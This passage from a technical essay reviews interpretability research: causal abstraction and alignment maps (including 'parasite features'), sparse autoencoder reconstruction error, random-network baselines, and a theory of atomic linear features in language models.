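Philosophers encountered a version of this problem earlier. Geiger and colleagues recount that early accounts of when a physical system runs a computation required only a mapping from the system's states to the computation's. Critics responded with "triviality arguments", which convinced many that the criteria had to be stricter. Causal abstraction is stricter because it also requires the system and the computation to match under interventions. The theorem shows that even this requirement is too weak unless the mapping is restricted.

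Some of these assumptions may not hold. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random initial weights almost surely satisfy the second, but only if the weights and activations are exact real numbers. The third can fail because some language models have words they can never rank first, though this seems to be rare in practice. The theorem also shows only that a perfect map exists. Sutter and colleagues tested by experiment whether gradient descent can find one from a limited set of examples.

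### Scores on untrained networks

One of their tasks was a larger version of the matching problem, in which each of the four items is a list of four random numbers. They trained a three-layer network to over 99% accuracy and compared three options: swapping neurons directly without a map, using a linear map of the kind DAS uses, and using a *reversible residual network*, a neural network whose input can be recovered from its output.

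With the linear map, IIA for the algorithm that checks both pairs dropped sharply in the third layer. Researchers would usually conclude from this that the network has both results in its early layers and has merged them by the third. With the non-linear map, the drop disappeared and IIA was close to perfect in every layer. Even on a network with random weights, the most complex map gave an IIA above 80%. But for an algorithm that stores the first item, IIA stayed near 50% with all three maps. The activations seem to contain that item, and the team suspects that their non-linear map was too small to use it.

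The other task was *indirect object identification*. A model reads, for example, "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters.

| Pythia models | Solve the task? | IIA with the non-linear map |
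| --- | --- | --- |
| All sizes, untrained | No | Perfect |
| 31M and 70M, fully trained | No | High, but below the untrained models |
| 160M and 410M, fully trained | Yes | Near-perfect |

So the score did not show whether a model could do the task. The theorem doesn't strictly cover these results, because it assumes a network that solves the task, and the untrained networks don't. But its construction suggests an explanation. The lookup table relies on the network only when the swap changes nothing. When the two inputs differ, the map can supply the answer, and the network only has to be able to output it.

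Sutter and colleagues list as a limitation that they cannot fully explain why the learned maps also work on unseen test data. The perfect map in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting, so we would expect a learned map to fail on new inputs. When they trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, its IIA was low. It had apparently learned something that carried over to new sentences but depended on the particular names.

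### What a non-linear success is worth

A powerful non-linear map may find a variable in a network where a linear map fails. This is evidence that the network stores the variable non-linearly only if the map would succeed less often on networks that don't have the variable. If it would succeed 95% of the time on both kinds of network, its success should not change a researcher's mind. The *non-linear representation dilemma* is that a search restricted to linear maps will miss any non-linear feature, while an unrestricted search will find features that are not there. The onion edit of the small recurrent networks avoids the dilemma because its formula was specific enough to fail on other networks.

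One remedy is to limit the map's complexity, or to report how the score changes with complexity. On the 410-million-parameter Pythia, an eight-layer map had a near-perfect score throughout training and even before training began. Maps with one or two layers reached that level only later. The linear map came close only in the fully trained model. Its score rose roughly in step with the model's own ability, which appeared around training step 3,000.

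This pattern seems to support the idea that a linear variable forms as the model learns. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. They also note that the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the map may have learned part of the task itself. Researchers working on probes had the same argument over complexity for years, and proposed several ways of trading accuracy against simplicity without settling on one. This was difficult partly because what counts as simple depends on the tools. A general-purpose map may need many layers to fit a rule that can be written in one line, and a shallow map may fit something that nobody could describe.

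Another remedy is to run the same search on an untrained network, a check that researchers also apply to sparse autoencoders. If the untrained network already scores 100%, the map is too strong, and the comparison can't reveal a real feature in the trained network because the score can't go any higher. The comparison is useful only for maps weak enough to score badly on random weights, so researchers still have to decide how weak the maps should be.

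Testing generalisation seems more promising, as long as the test inputs differ in kind from the training inputs. In the matching task, the items are lists of random numbers, so the test inputs were almost certainly new to the map, yet it still scored over 80% on an untrained network. Presumably the map itself had learned to compare the items. The test with new names was harder because the map could not have learned which activations go with names missing from its training data. If the network really computes a variable for all names, a map to that variable should still work on new ones. Geiger and colleagues also argue that generalisation and prediction are the best way to study which maps to allow.

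### An inactive pathway

Restricting the search to linear maps avoids the theorem, but a linear map can still produce a convincing false result. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described one way this can happen, which requires two perpendicular directions. The first separates the inputs but has no effect on the output. The second is called dormant because it does not separate the inputs, but it would affect the output if something pushed the activation along it.

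For example, let the first number of an activation be 1 for French text and −1 for other text, and suppose later layers ignore it. Let the second number be 0 for both, and suppose that the model would write in French if it ever rose above 0.5. Take a non-French base, $(-1, 0)$, and a French source, $(1, 0)$:

| What is swapped | Resulting activation | Does the model write in French? |
| --- | --- | --- |
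| The first number | $(1, 0)$ | No |
| The second number | $(-1, 0)$ | No |
| The amount along the diagonal $(1, 1)$ | $(0, 1)$ | Yes |

The third swap works because the source has a larger value along the diagonal than the base, and adding the difference raises both numbers by 1. An experimenter who found the diagonal with DAS would report it as a direction that controls the output language. In normal use, though, the second number never carries that information.

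Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that using an ignored direction doesn't make a result false. (Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers.) *Parasite Features* summarises the reply as saying that a genuine representation need not be perpendicular to the directions that later layers ignore. Suppose French text produced $(1, 1)$ and other text $(-1, -1)$. The diagonal would then be a real feature, even though later layers would read only part of it. This seems right, and it suggests checking whether the second number differs between French and other text before anyone intervenes, as it does in the real case but not in the illusion.

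### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter et al., 2026) describes a related problem that this check would not catch. Both directions can be active in normal use, and the model may rely on each of them for something, but the two are unrelated.

In their example from English grammar, a model might have one direction that separates "the man" from "the woman" and another that makes the next verb singular or plural. An alignment map can connect the two, so that copying "gender" from one sentence to another changes "is" to "are". The test then supports an absurd algorithm in which "the woman" takes a plural verb. A *parasite feature* is a false variable like this, made by using one direction to read the input and an unrelated one to change the output.

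When a linear map swaps a single coordinate, the edit always has the form

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \big(r^\top (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\big)\, w,$$

where $r$ is the direction that the map reads and $w$ is the one that it writes. In a rotation the two are the same. A general invertible linear map can read gender and write verb number, and it can also amplify the signal on the way.

The paper proves that a perfectly successful linear map exists whenever both directions exist, are not parallel, and meet a condition that amounts to

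$$\frac{m + t}{D} < \frac{g}{s}.$$

The left side is the amplification the map needs. Activations for the two genders are at least $D$ apart along the reading direction, and the edit has to move even the most extreme activation, at distance $m$ from the centre of the writing direction, past the threshold at distance $t$ on the other side. The right side is the most amplification the map can have before swaps between two sentences about men also change the verb. Two such sentences can differ by up to $s$ along the reading direction, and the amplified difference must stay below $g$, the smallest distance from any activation to a threshold.

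For instance, if $D = 6$, $m = 2$ and $t = 1$, the map must amplify by a factor of more than 0.5. With $g = 1$ and $s = 0.2$, it can amplify by a factor of up to 5. Tight, well-separated clusters meet the condition easily, and researchers also look for such clusters as a sign of a clean linear feature. Rotations can produce parasites too, but under stricter conditions, because they cannot amplify.

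The team's experiments used a rotation followed by a linear map on two of the resulting coordinates, which is only slightly more flexible than standard DAS. On Pythia-1B, this method linked gender to verb number more strongly than a rotation alone did. On GPT-2 Medium, however, a rotation alone worked equally well. At its best layer, it made the absurd verb form about 13 times more likely relative to the other form (converted from the reported logarithmic score of 2.53). Ordinary DAS may therefore already be finding parasites in some models.

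Nobody would seriously propose that gender controls verb number, so that parasite is harmless. Another experiment tested a variable that researchers had seriously proposed, the carried 1 in two-digit addition. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of these sums right. A rotation cannot find a carry variable in it, but the slightly more flexible map can. If the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11, which has no carry, swapping the carry variable should change the answer from 91 to 81, and at layer 20 it usually does.

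Three further results suggest that this variable is a parasite:

- When the team moved activations around the plane that the map had found, the inputs separated along one diagonal and the outputs changed along the other. For real agreement between subject and verb, the inputs already lay in the region that produced the matching verb.
- Removing the plane altogether left accuracy at 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model. Removing random planes gave 99.12%, with a variation of 0.13. The drop is a little larger than chance alone would suggest, but the model clearly does not depend on the plane. (Models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this isn't conclusive.)
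- The same kind of map could make the carry add any number from 1 to 9 to the answer instead of 10, with at least 96.6% accuracy each time.

The last result is the most convincing, and it suggests a control for other researchers. Before concluding that a carry adds 10, they can train the same map to make the carry add 3. If that works equally well, the original success is little evidence of how the model adds.

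A map can generalise to new words and still have this problem. In another test, the team trained a map to make reviews of entertainment come out as "positive" and reviews of food as "negative", regardless of the adjectives. On nouns and adjectives that were not in its training data, the map still made the target label 37 times more likely relative to the other one. The lookup table for names failed on new words, but this map carries over to them easily because it is built on two general directions.

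A successful linear swap therefore supports a linear feature only if the reading and writing directions belong to the same variable. Finding a parasite also does not show that the proposed variable is missing. Llama may store the carried 1 in a non-linear form, as the paper acknowledges, or it may add two-digit numbers without representing a carry.

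## What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

Unlike an alignment map, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not need anyone to propose a variable first. It leaves two things unexplained that bear on the linear representation hypothesis (LRH). The first is the part of each activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, which might contain a non-linear feature. The second is the set of latents that nobody can describe, some of which might be uninterpretable linear features. Each has several possible causes, so their sizes alone are not enough to tell whether the LRH is false or is true with some uninterpretable features.

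### What an SAE optimises

An SAE turns an activation $x$ into a code $z$, and the code back into an approximate activation $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ measures how strongly each latent responds, $b_{\text{enc}}$ shifts those responses up or down, and $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the latents' directions, and $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a fixed offset. In the traditional version, training minimises

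$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1\big].$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the active latents, weighted by $\lambda$, which pushes the SAE to use few of them. The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate those strengths. For example, if the activation is $(2, 0)$ and the SAE has a latent for $(1, 0)$, using it at strength $z$ gives a loss of $(2 - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is lowest at $z = 2 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the best strength is 1.9 instead of 2.

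Newer designs mostly avoid this shrinkage. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ strongest latents and has no sparsity penalty, while a JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent and is penalized for the number of active latents instead of their strengths. Researchers call the average number of active latents $L_0$. They usually report *explained variance*, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for a reconstruction no better than always predicting the average activation.

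This objective scores a sum by how short it is and how close it is to $x$, regardless of what its terms mean or what the model does with the activation.

### Splitting the error in two

Leo Gao and colleagues found that as SAEs get larger, their error seems to level off above zero. They guessed that activations contain something, such as noise, that is denser than the sparse features an SAE looks for.

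Engels, Logan Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined SAE reconstruction error. They took public SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B and collected about 247,000 activations. They fitted a linear map from the activation to the SAE's error on 150,000 of these and tested it on the rest.

The map explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE; the figure is about half in the paper's summary. A linear probe explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length.

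Engels and colleagues call the part of the SAE's error that the map predicts *linear error* and the rest *non-linear error*. Features that the SAE has not learned would produce linear error. Suppose an activation has three numbers, each holding one feature, and the SAE has latents for only the first two. Its error is then $(0, 0, x_3)$, which a linear map can copy from the activation.

Linear error shrank as the SAEs grew, as one would expect if larger SAEs learn more features. In the middle layers, non-linear error hardly changed with SAE size when $L_0$ stayed the same, both on average and for individual tokens. It fell when the SAEs could use more latents at once. Larger SAEs did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

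The team replaced activations with their reconstructions, which makes the model's predictions worse, and then added back one part of the error to measure its effect. Restoring each part recovered a share of the loss roughly in proportion to its size, with linear error perhaps recovering slightly more. So the predictions depend on both parts. But any error of the same size may do damage, whatever it consists of, so this result doesn't show that either part contains a feature.

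The team also trained new SAEs separately on the linear and non-linear error, using a case where the two were about equally large. The SAE for non-linear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on automated explanation.

### Non-linear error without non-linear features

An SAE can leave non-linear error even when every feature is a direction, so this error does not measure the share of a model that violates the LRH. In the example with three directions on a plane, the SAE rebuilt single features perfectly but only half of the two-feature activation $(1, 1.73)$, leaving an error of $(0.5, 0.87)$. No linear map can predict all of these errors, even with an offset, because a map that gives zero for all three single features gives zero everywhere on the plane. The non-linearity comes from the threshold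 in the SAE's encoder.

A non-linear feature can also cause error that is entirely linear. Suppose a network stores a loop counter as the length of a two-dimensional vector within its activation, and the SAE ignores those two dimensions. They then make up the whole error, and a linear map can copy them from the activation. The error counts as linear because it depends linearly on the activation, regardless of how the activation depends on the counter.

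Engels and colleagues reach much the same view in an appendix. They adopt Lewis Smith's weak LRH and write the activation as

$$x = \sum_i w_i y_i + \mathrm{Dense}(x),$$

where the $y_i$ are linear features with strengths $w_i$, and $\mathrm{Dense}(x)$ is anything else, from noise to onion codes. The SAE's error then has three sources: the dense part, the linear features it has not learned, and mistakes that the SAE itself introduces. They argue that the linear map mostly picks up the first two. On this account, non-linear error consists largely of the SAE's own mistakes.

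They tested the argument on artificial activations made from an SAE's own reconstructions, so that they knew every component. Noise added to the activations represented the dense part, and noise added to the SAE's output represented its mistakes. The method's estimates of the two correlated with the amounts actually added at 0.98 and 0.90, and each estimate was nearly unrelated to the other kind of noise. But when they built the activations from random vectors, the method failed even without noise. They consider the first kind of artificial data more realistic, and cite earlier findings that random vectors are a poor substitute for language model activations.

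If the encoder causes the error, a better encoder should reduce it. Engels and colleagues kept the learned directions of some Gemma SAEs and replaced the one-step encoder with a search for a good combination of the same number of latents. In the plane example, a thorough search would remove the error completely. In Gemma, the search reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the non-linear part almost unchanged.

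This counts against a weak encoder as the main cause, but non-linear features are not the only other explanation. The search was greedy, so it could miss the best combination of latents. It also could not correct slightly wrong directions, or add latents when the limit on active ones was too tight. A limit that was too tight would fit the finding that non-linear error falls as $L_0$ rises.

One of their tests offers some direct support for the LRH without requiring a name for any feature. If an activation is a sum of perpendicular features that are each either off or on at a fixed strength, its squared length is a linear function of the activation. With two features of strength 2, the activations $(2, 0)$, $(0, 2)$ and $(2, 2)$ have squared lengths 4, 4 and 8, and multiplying each by the vector $(2, 2)$ gives the same three numbers. A linear function predicted the squared lengths of real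 activations almost perfectly. It also did well on linear error, but noticeably worse on non-linear error. Engels and colleagues call the first result reassuring for the LRH, but other structures would pass the test too. For example, activations dominated by one large and fairly steady number would do well, because squaring is almost linear over a narrow range.

### Covering a circle with directions

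A small error does not prove that features are linear either. Suppose a model stores the time of day as a point on a circle of radius 1, and an SAE covers the circle with $n$ evenly spaced directions, only one of which is active at a time. Neighbouring directions are $2\pi/n$ apart, so every point is within $\pi/n$ of the nearest one. The best multiple of a direction at angle $\theta$ from the point leaves an error of length $\sin\theta$, so the largest error is $\sin(\pi/n)$, which approaches 0 as $n$ grows.

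| Directions | Largest error | Explained variance, if all times are equally common |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 0.43 | 93.5% |
| 32 | 0.10 | 99.7% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 99.97% |

If two latents can be active at once, three directions are enough to reconstruct every point exactly. In either case the SAE fits the circle well, and in a dictionary of 100 latents, each would have a simple description, such as "shortly before noon". A researcher who looked only at the reconstruction error and the descriptions would conclude that the model has 100 one-dimensional features.

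The same method works on a code that is non-linear in every sense discussed so far. In the two-letter illustration of the onion code, each of the eight sequences has a different state. An SAE could reconstruct all eight states perfectly by giving each its own latent, but it would still have no latent for "the third symbol is A".

An SAE needs many more directions to do this as the number of possibilities grows. Csordás and colleagues' networks stored up to nine symbols from a set of 30, which allows about 20 trillion sequences of the full length. An SAE with one direction active at a time needs at least 50,000 directions to cover a sphere in five dimensions to within 0.1. A large SAE can therefore reconstruct a simple curve without noticeable error, but it is more likely to leave an error on a richer non-linear structure.

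An SAE can also reconstruct activations well but miss features that are directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated 100-dimensional artificial activations by adding up about 20 random directions at a time from a set of 3,200. They trained SAEs with the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. One of these designs matched 3 of the 3,200, with a match defined as a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9% of the features.

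When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, explained variance was 71%. TopK found 43% of the features and the other three found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test would only be harder, because real features are also correlated. But their test is harsher than usual in one respect, since it has one active feature for every five dimensions, whereas their main SAEs for a real model use one active latent for every 14. The experiment does show that an SAE with 71% explained variance may have missed most of the features, even if the strong LRH is true of the network.

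### Latents that nobody can describe

A large SAE has tens of thousands of latents, too many for people to inspect by hand, so researchers use language models to describe them. Korznikov and colleagues sampled 200 latents from each SAE. For each latent, they gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the texts that activated it most and asked for a short description. They then gave a second copy of the model only that description and 100 new texts, half of which activated the latent, and had it predict which ones did. The score is the fraction of correct predictions, so guessing would give 0.5.

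The average score for one type of SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B was 0.90. Since no latent can score above 1, at most a third of the latents can have scored 0.7 or less, and at most a fifth can have scored 0.5 or less. There could still be many failures, since a third of this dictionary's 73,728 latents is more than 24,000.

A description can score high without being precise. Suppose a latent responds only to tennis and its description is "sport". If one random text in twenty is about some sport, the second model will get all 50 tennis texts right and about 47 or 48 of the 50 random texts, for a score of roughly 0.97.

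A low score has at least three possible explanations. The explainer may have failed because it had only a handful of texts to work from and had to describe them in one short phrase. For example, it could give a wrong explanation of Lewis Smith's singular and plural latents, because their top texts did not reveal their role. An explainer that uses only inputs would also do poorly on a latent whose role is its effect on the output. Alternatively, the SAE may have failed by producing a latent that mixes several features the model uses separately. The latent is a candidate for an uninterpretable linear feature only if neither the explainer nor the SAE caused the low score.

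Each explanation predicts something different. If the explainer is at fault, the latent's score should rise with a stronger explainer model, more examples or information about the latent's effects. If the SAE is at fault, the latent should change or disappear when the SAE is retrained. If the latent represents an uninterpretable feature, its score should stay low with a better explainer, the latent should reappear after retraining, and the model should use the feature.

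The natural way to test whether a model uses a latent is to remove it. Setting latent $j$ to zero subtracts $z_j d_j$ from the activation, where $d_j$ is the latent's direction, and the researcher measures how much the model's predictions change. Removing almost anything has some effect, so a fair test compares poorly explained latents with well-explained ones that are active equally often and equally strongly. If removing the poorly explained latents changes the predictions as much, the model depends on something along those directions that the descriptions miss. Engels and colleagues' results are indirect evidence that this can happen. Latents from the non-linear error were harder to describe than those from the linear error, yet the non-linear error affected the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest.

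### SAEs on networks that have learned nothing

If describable latents reflect what a model has learned, an SAE trained on an untrained model should have few of them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some of the random networks were the models before training. For others, the team replaced a trained model's weights with random numbers of similar size, either keeping or also replacing the learned vector for each token. As a control, they gave a trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, so no token had a consistent representation.

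The main score came from a task called *fuzzing*, in which a language model uses a latent's description to judge whether the right tokens in a text have been marked. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped across the layers, while the control scored close to chance. The smaller random networks scored relatively low. Trained and random networks were also much closer to each other in explained variance than either was to the control.

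A different measure did separate trained networks from random ones. For each latent, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of its activity over tokens, which is 0 bits for a latent that responds to a single token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. In trained networks, the entropy rose in later layers, which suggests that the latents there track something more abstract than individual tokens. In random networks, it was generally lower and did not rise with depth.

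Single-token latents in an untrained network are unsurprising because text is itself sparse, with each position holding one token out of tens of thousands. If an input $x = Dz$ is a sum of a few columns of $D$ with strengths $z$, then multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, a sum of new directions with the same strengths. Random non-linear layers don't preserve this sparse structure exactly. In toy experiments, though, Heap and colleagues found that a small random network's output was fairly easy to reconstruct from a few directions even when its input had no such structure. They leave open whether the results for language models are explained by the network preserving sparsity in the text or by the network introducing it.

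In the discussion thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter pointed out that single-token latents are the easiest kind to explain, since "active on this token" is a simple rule for a language model to apply. The commenter added that the random-network latents shown in the paper's appendix were all of this kind. In a similar control on a one-layer model in 2023, Anthropic found latents for tokens such as "span" and "file", along with others its researchers could not make sense of. They concluded that training creates a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone does. Heap and colleagues don't dispute this. They claim only that average scores fail to show the difference.

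A direction for "span" in a random network is linear and easy to interpret, but the network does nothing useful with it. Some of the well-explained latents in a trained model may also come from the text and do nothing useful in the model. A latent therefore counts as evidence for the weak LRH only if the model uses it.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised the SAE instead. In one baseline, they fixed the latents' directions at random values and trained the rest. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights, so training could adjust only the thresholds and the directions. In the third, the "soft-frozen" baseline, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

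They compared these with fully trained SAEs on two tests besides reconstruction and explanation. The probing test picks the latents that respond most differently to a concept, such as positive sentiment, and trains a classifier on one or five of them. The editing test copies some latents from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris", to make the model place Paris in Japan while still answering that Parisians speak French. These are the results for one type of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

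| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they say that the baselines match trained SAEs, because their headline comparison takes the best baseline for each test and no single baseline does well on all of them. Across models, layers and SAE types, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance and in 41 of 60 on one-latent probing and editing. With five latents, the trained SAE in the table made errors 15% of the time and the best baseline 20%. The editing test can also be uninformative. Its score is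 the average of two rates, how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. At layer 19, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.51.

The explanation score depends only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. The soft-frozen SAE averaged 0.88, close to the trained SAE's 0.90, but its encoder was free to learn. The SAE with a random encoder is a fairer baseline, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7. For the trained SAE, the average of 0.90 implies that at least two-thirds did. So the explanation score does distinguish a trained encoder's latents from a random encoder's.

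The soft-frozen directions are also less random than they sound, because they can turn substantially towards real features. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a cosine limit of 0.8 makes it practically impossible for any latent to line up closely with a given feature. They are right about close alignment, but a vector that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When the team tightened the limit to 0.95, which still allows a cosine of 0.31, explained variance fell to 0.69 and the editing score to 0.68.

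A weaker form of the criticism of the tests still holds despite these objections. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some random ones will separate almost any concept by chance, so a fairly good probing score for the best latent is weak evidence about the rest. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audited SAEBench, the standard suite that includes the probing and editing tests. It found that two of the suite's other metrics were unreliable at their usual settings, and that the remaining metrics were noisier than expected when repeated on the same SAE. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that when computing power is limited, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the directions from separate training runs are barely more alike than random ones.

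Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves, and suggest that any new design should beat the baselines by a wide margin. Such a margin would show that the SAE had learned something about the model's activations, but not that the model's features are directions. For example, an SAE that used 100 latents to cover a circular feature would easily beat a random SAE, even though the feature is not a single direction.

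## Testing for a fixed set of atomic features without naming them

If a network represents everything with a fixed set of atoms, SAEs trained on it separately should find the same ones. Lewis Smith suggested this prediction but knew of no evidence for it, even in toy models. Researchers can test it without understanding the latents, by comparing the vectors from two SAEs. A latent for a loop counter that appears in both is as much evidence as one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

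### Latents that change with the seed and the size

The early results were discouraging. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and data and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. In SAEs with about 131,000 latents on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents reappeared under a different seed. They found similar disagreement across three language models, several layers and several SAE designs. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than older SAEs that penalize total activation strength, even at equal sparsity. They concluded that an SAE is a useful way to break up activations, but not a complete list of the features a model uses.

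Changing the size of an SAE also changes what it finds. In *feature splitting*, a small SAE has one latent for San Francisco and a larger one has separate latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, Alcatraz and the Presidio. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) describes *absorption*, in which a narrow latent activates in place of a broad one on some inputs. For example, a latent for "begins with S" might not activate on an S-word that has its own latent. Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs of different sizes do not yield one canonical set of units. Looking back on his post, Smith described SAEs as a tool for exploring a model, not for finding its "ground truth" variables.

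None of this refutes the existence of atoms. In the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, atoms existed by construction, and three of the four SAE designs missed nearly all of them. Two such SAEs could easily learn different features. We can't learn anything from such differences unless we know which atoms an imperfect SAE should find.

### The postulate and its uniqueness theorem

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, try to answer that question. (They also wrote the paper on how many features a layer can store.) Their starting point is the LRH, stated as a postulate:

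$$f(x) = A\,z(x).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the vector the model produces for input $x$, the $M$ columns of $A$ are the atomic directions, and $z(x)$ lists the strength of each direction. The strengths are never negative, and at most $K$ are positive for each input.

The directions must also be distinct enough for the strengths to be recoverable. For some fixed $\gamma > 0$, every list $v$ with at most $2K$ non-zero entries has to satisfy

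$$\lVert Av \rVert \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert.$$

If any set of up to $2K$ feature directions is linearly independent, two different lists of strengths with at most $K$ non-zero entries each can never give the same activation, because their difference has at most $2K$ non-zero entries. Three directions on a plane, 120 degrees apart, meet this condition for $K = 1$, when only one feature is on at a time. They fail it for $K = 2$, because the three vectors add up to zero. The condition guarantees that some method can recover the strengths from the activation, but a linear probe may not be able to.

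The first theorem is about rival dictionaries, which are other sets of directions that rebuild every activation exactly and meet the same condition. No rival can rebuild the activations with fewer than $K$ directions per input. A rival with the same $M$ and $K$ must be the same dictionary in a different order. A rival with fewer than $M$ directions must use at least $2K$ of them on some input. So if the postulate holds and the inputs are varied enough, there is only one efficient way to write the activations as short sums, and it is reasonable to call the directions in those sums atoms.

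"Varied enough" is a strong requirement, which Peng and colleagues call richness. Every set of $K$ atoms has to occur together, with strengths so varied that no finite number of smaller flat subspaces contains them all. For 131,072 atoms of which 128 are on at once, there are roughly $10^{439}$ such sets. A model that accepts texts up to a fixed length has only finitely many inputs, and a finite set of points always fits on a finite number of lines, so no such model strictly meets the requirement when $K$ is at least 2. The theorem is better read as a statement about an idealised model. Peng and colleagues used AI to help prove their theorems and published versions checked with the proof software Lean, so the theory's assumptions are more open to doubt than its proofs.

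Hierarchies are a more ordinary case where richness fails, since no text is about a poodle without being about a dog. Suppose "dog" has direction $(1, 0)$ and "poodle" adds $(0, 1)$, so that a text about a poodle gives $(1, 1)$. We could equally say that the poodle direction is $(-1, 1)$ and that "dog" has strength 2 in poodle texts, since $2 \cdot (1, 0) + (-1, 1) = (1, 1)$. Each feature is active on the same texts in both accounts, but the direction for "poodle" differs, and so does the vector we would add to steer towards it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the pattern of activity is recoverable in such cases.

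### What a dictionary that is too small should contain

Nobody knows $M$ for a real model, and it is probably far larger than the number of latents in any SAE. The second theorem, the *recovery principle*, covers SAEs with fewer than $M$ latents. As such an SAE grows, it should recover more atoms, starting with those most common in its training data.

Suppose someone looks out of the window every day and sees a tree by a sidewalk. With a very small vocabulary, this person might invent the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, they would then need a second word, "nosidewalk". This vocabulary has two words, the same number as "tree" and "sidewalk", but describing a lone tree takes both of them. In vector form, let "tree" be $(1, 0)$ and "sidewalk" be $(0, 1)$. The invented words are $(1, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, and their sum is a tree. They can't describe a lone sidewalk, because "nosidewalk"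 would need a negative strength. As long as trees and sidewalks sometimes occur apart, the ordinary words are the better choice.

The theorem turns this into a threshold. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is on, with the atoms sorted from most to least common. An SAE of size $m$ recovers atom $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_j,$$

where $C$ does not depend on $m$ or $M$. The sum measures how much of the data's content has no room in the SAE. The guarantee requires an SAE that uses the correct $K$ and comes within a constant factor of the lowest possible error. No atom may be too closely tied to another, and the strengths must be well spread out.

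The guarantee is weak. If $p_i$ falls off as $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$, the sum is of order $m^{1-\alpha}$, and the number of atoms that meet the condition is of order $m^{1-1/\alpha}$. For $\alpha = 2$, that number is $\sqrt{m}$ times an unknown constant. Ignoring the constant, this gives 64 atoms for an SAE of size 4,096 and 362 for one of size 131,072. The theory therefore predicts that separate SAEs will share a core of common atoms, but not how large that core will be.

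Simulations suggest that it can be much larger than the guarantee. Peng and colleagues generated data in 512 dimensions by adding up eight atoms at a time from a set of 4,096, then trained SAEs of several sizes. In one typical setting, 94% to 96% of the latents in each SAE had a counterpart with a similar pattern of activity in every larger SAE. Smith had found no such toy evidence. These simulations provide it, but only for data built from atoms and for SAEs set to the right sparsity.

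The theory also offers an explanation of feature splitting. Suppose "pet" is an atom that is on whenever "cat" or "dog" is. An SAE with room for one latent does best with a mix of mostly "pet" and a little of each animal, which responds to every pet. With room for two, it does best with "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", and no latent covers pets in general. With room for three, it can have "pet", "cat" and "dog". The broad latent should disappear at middle sizes and return at large ones. Peng and colleagues call the mixed latents molecules. They suggest that the cluster around the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's SAEs consists of molecules that share a San Francisco atom, because those SAEs used too few latents at a time.

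### Results on two embedding models

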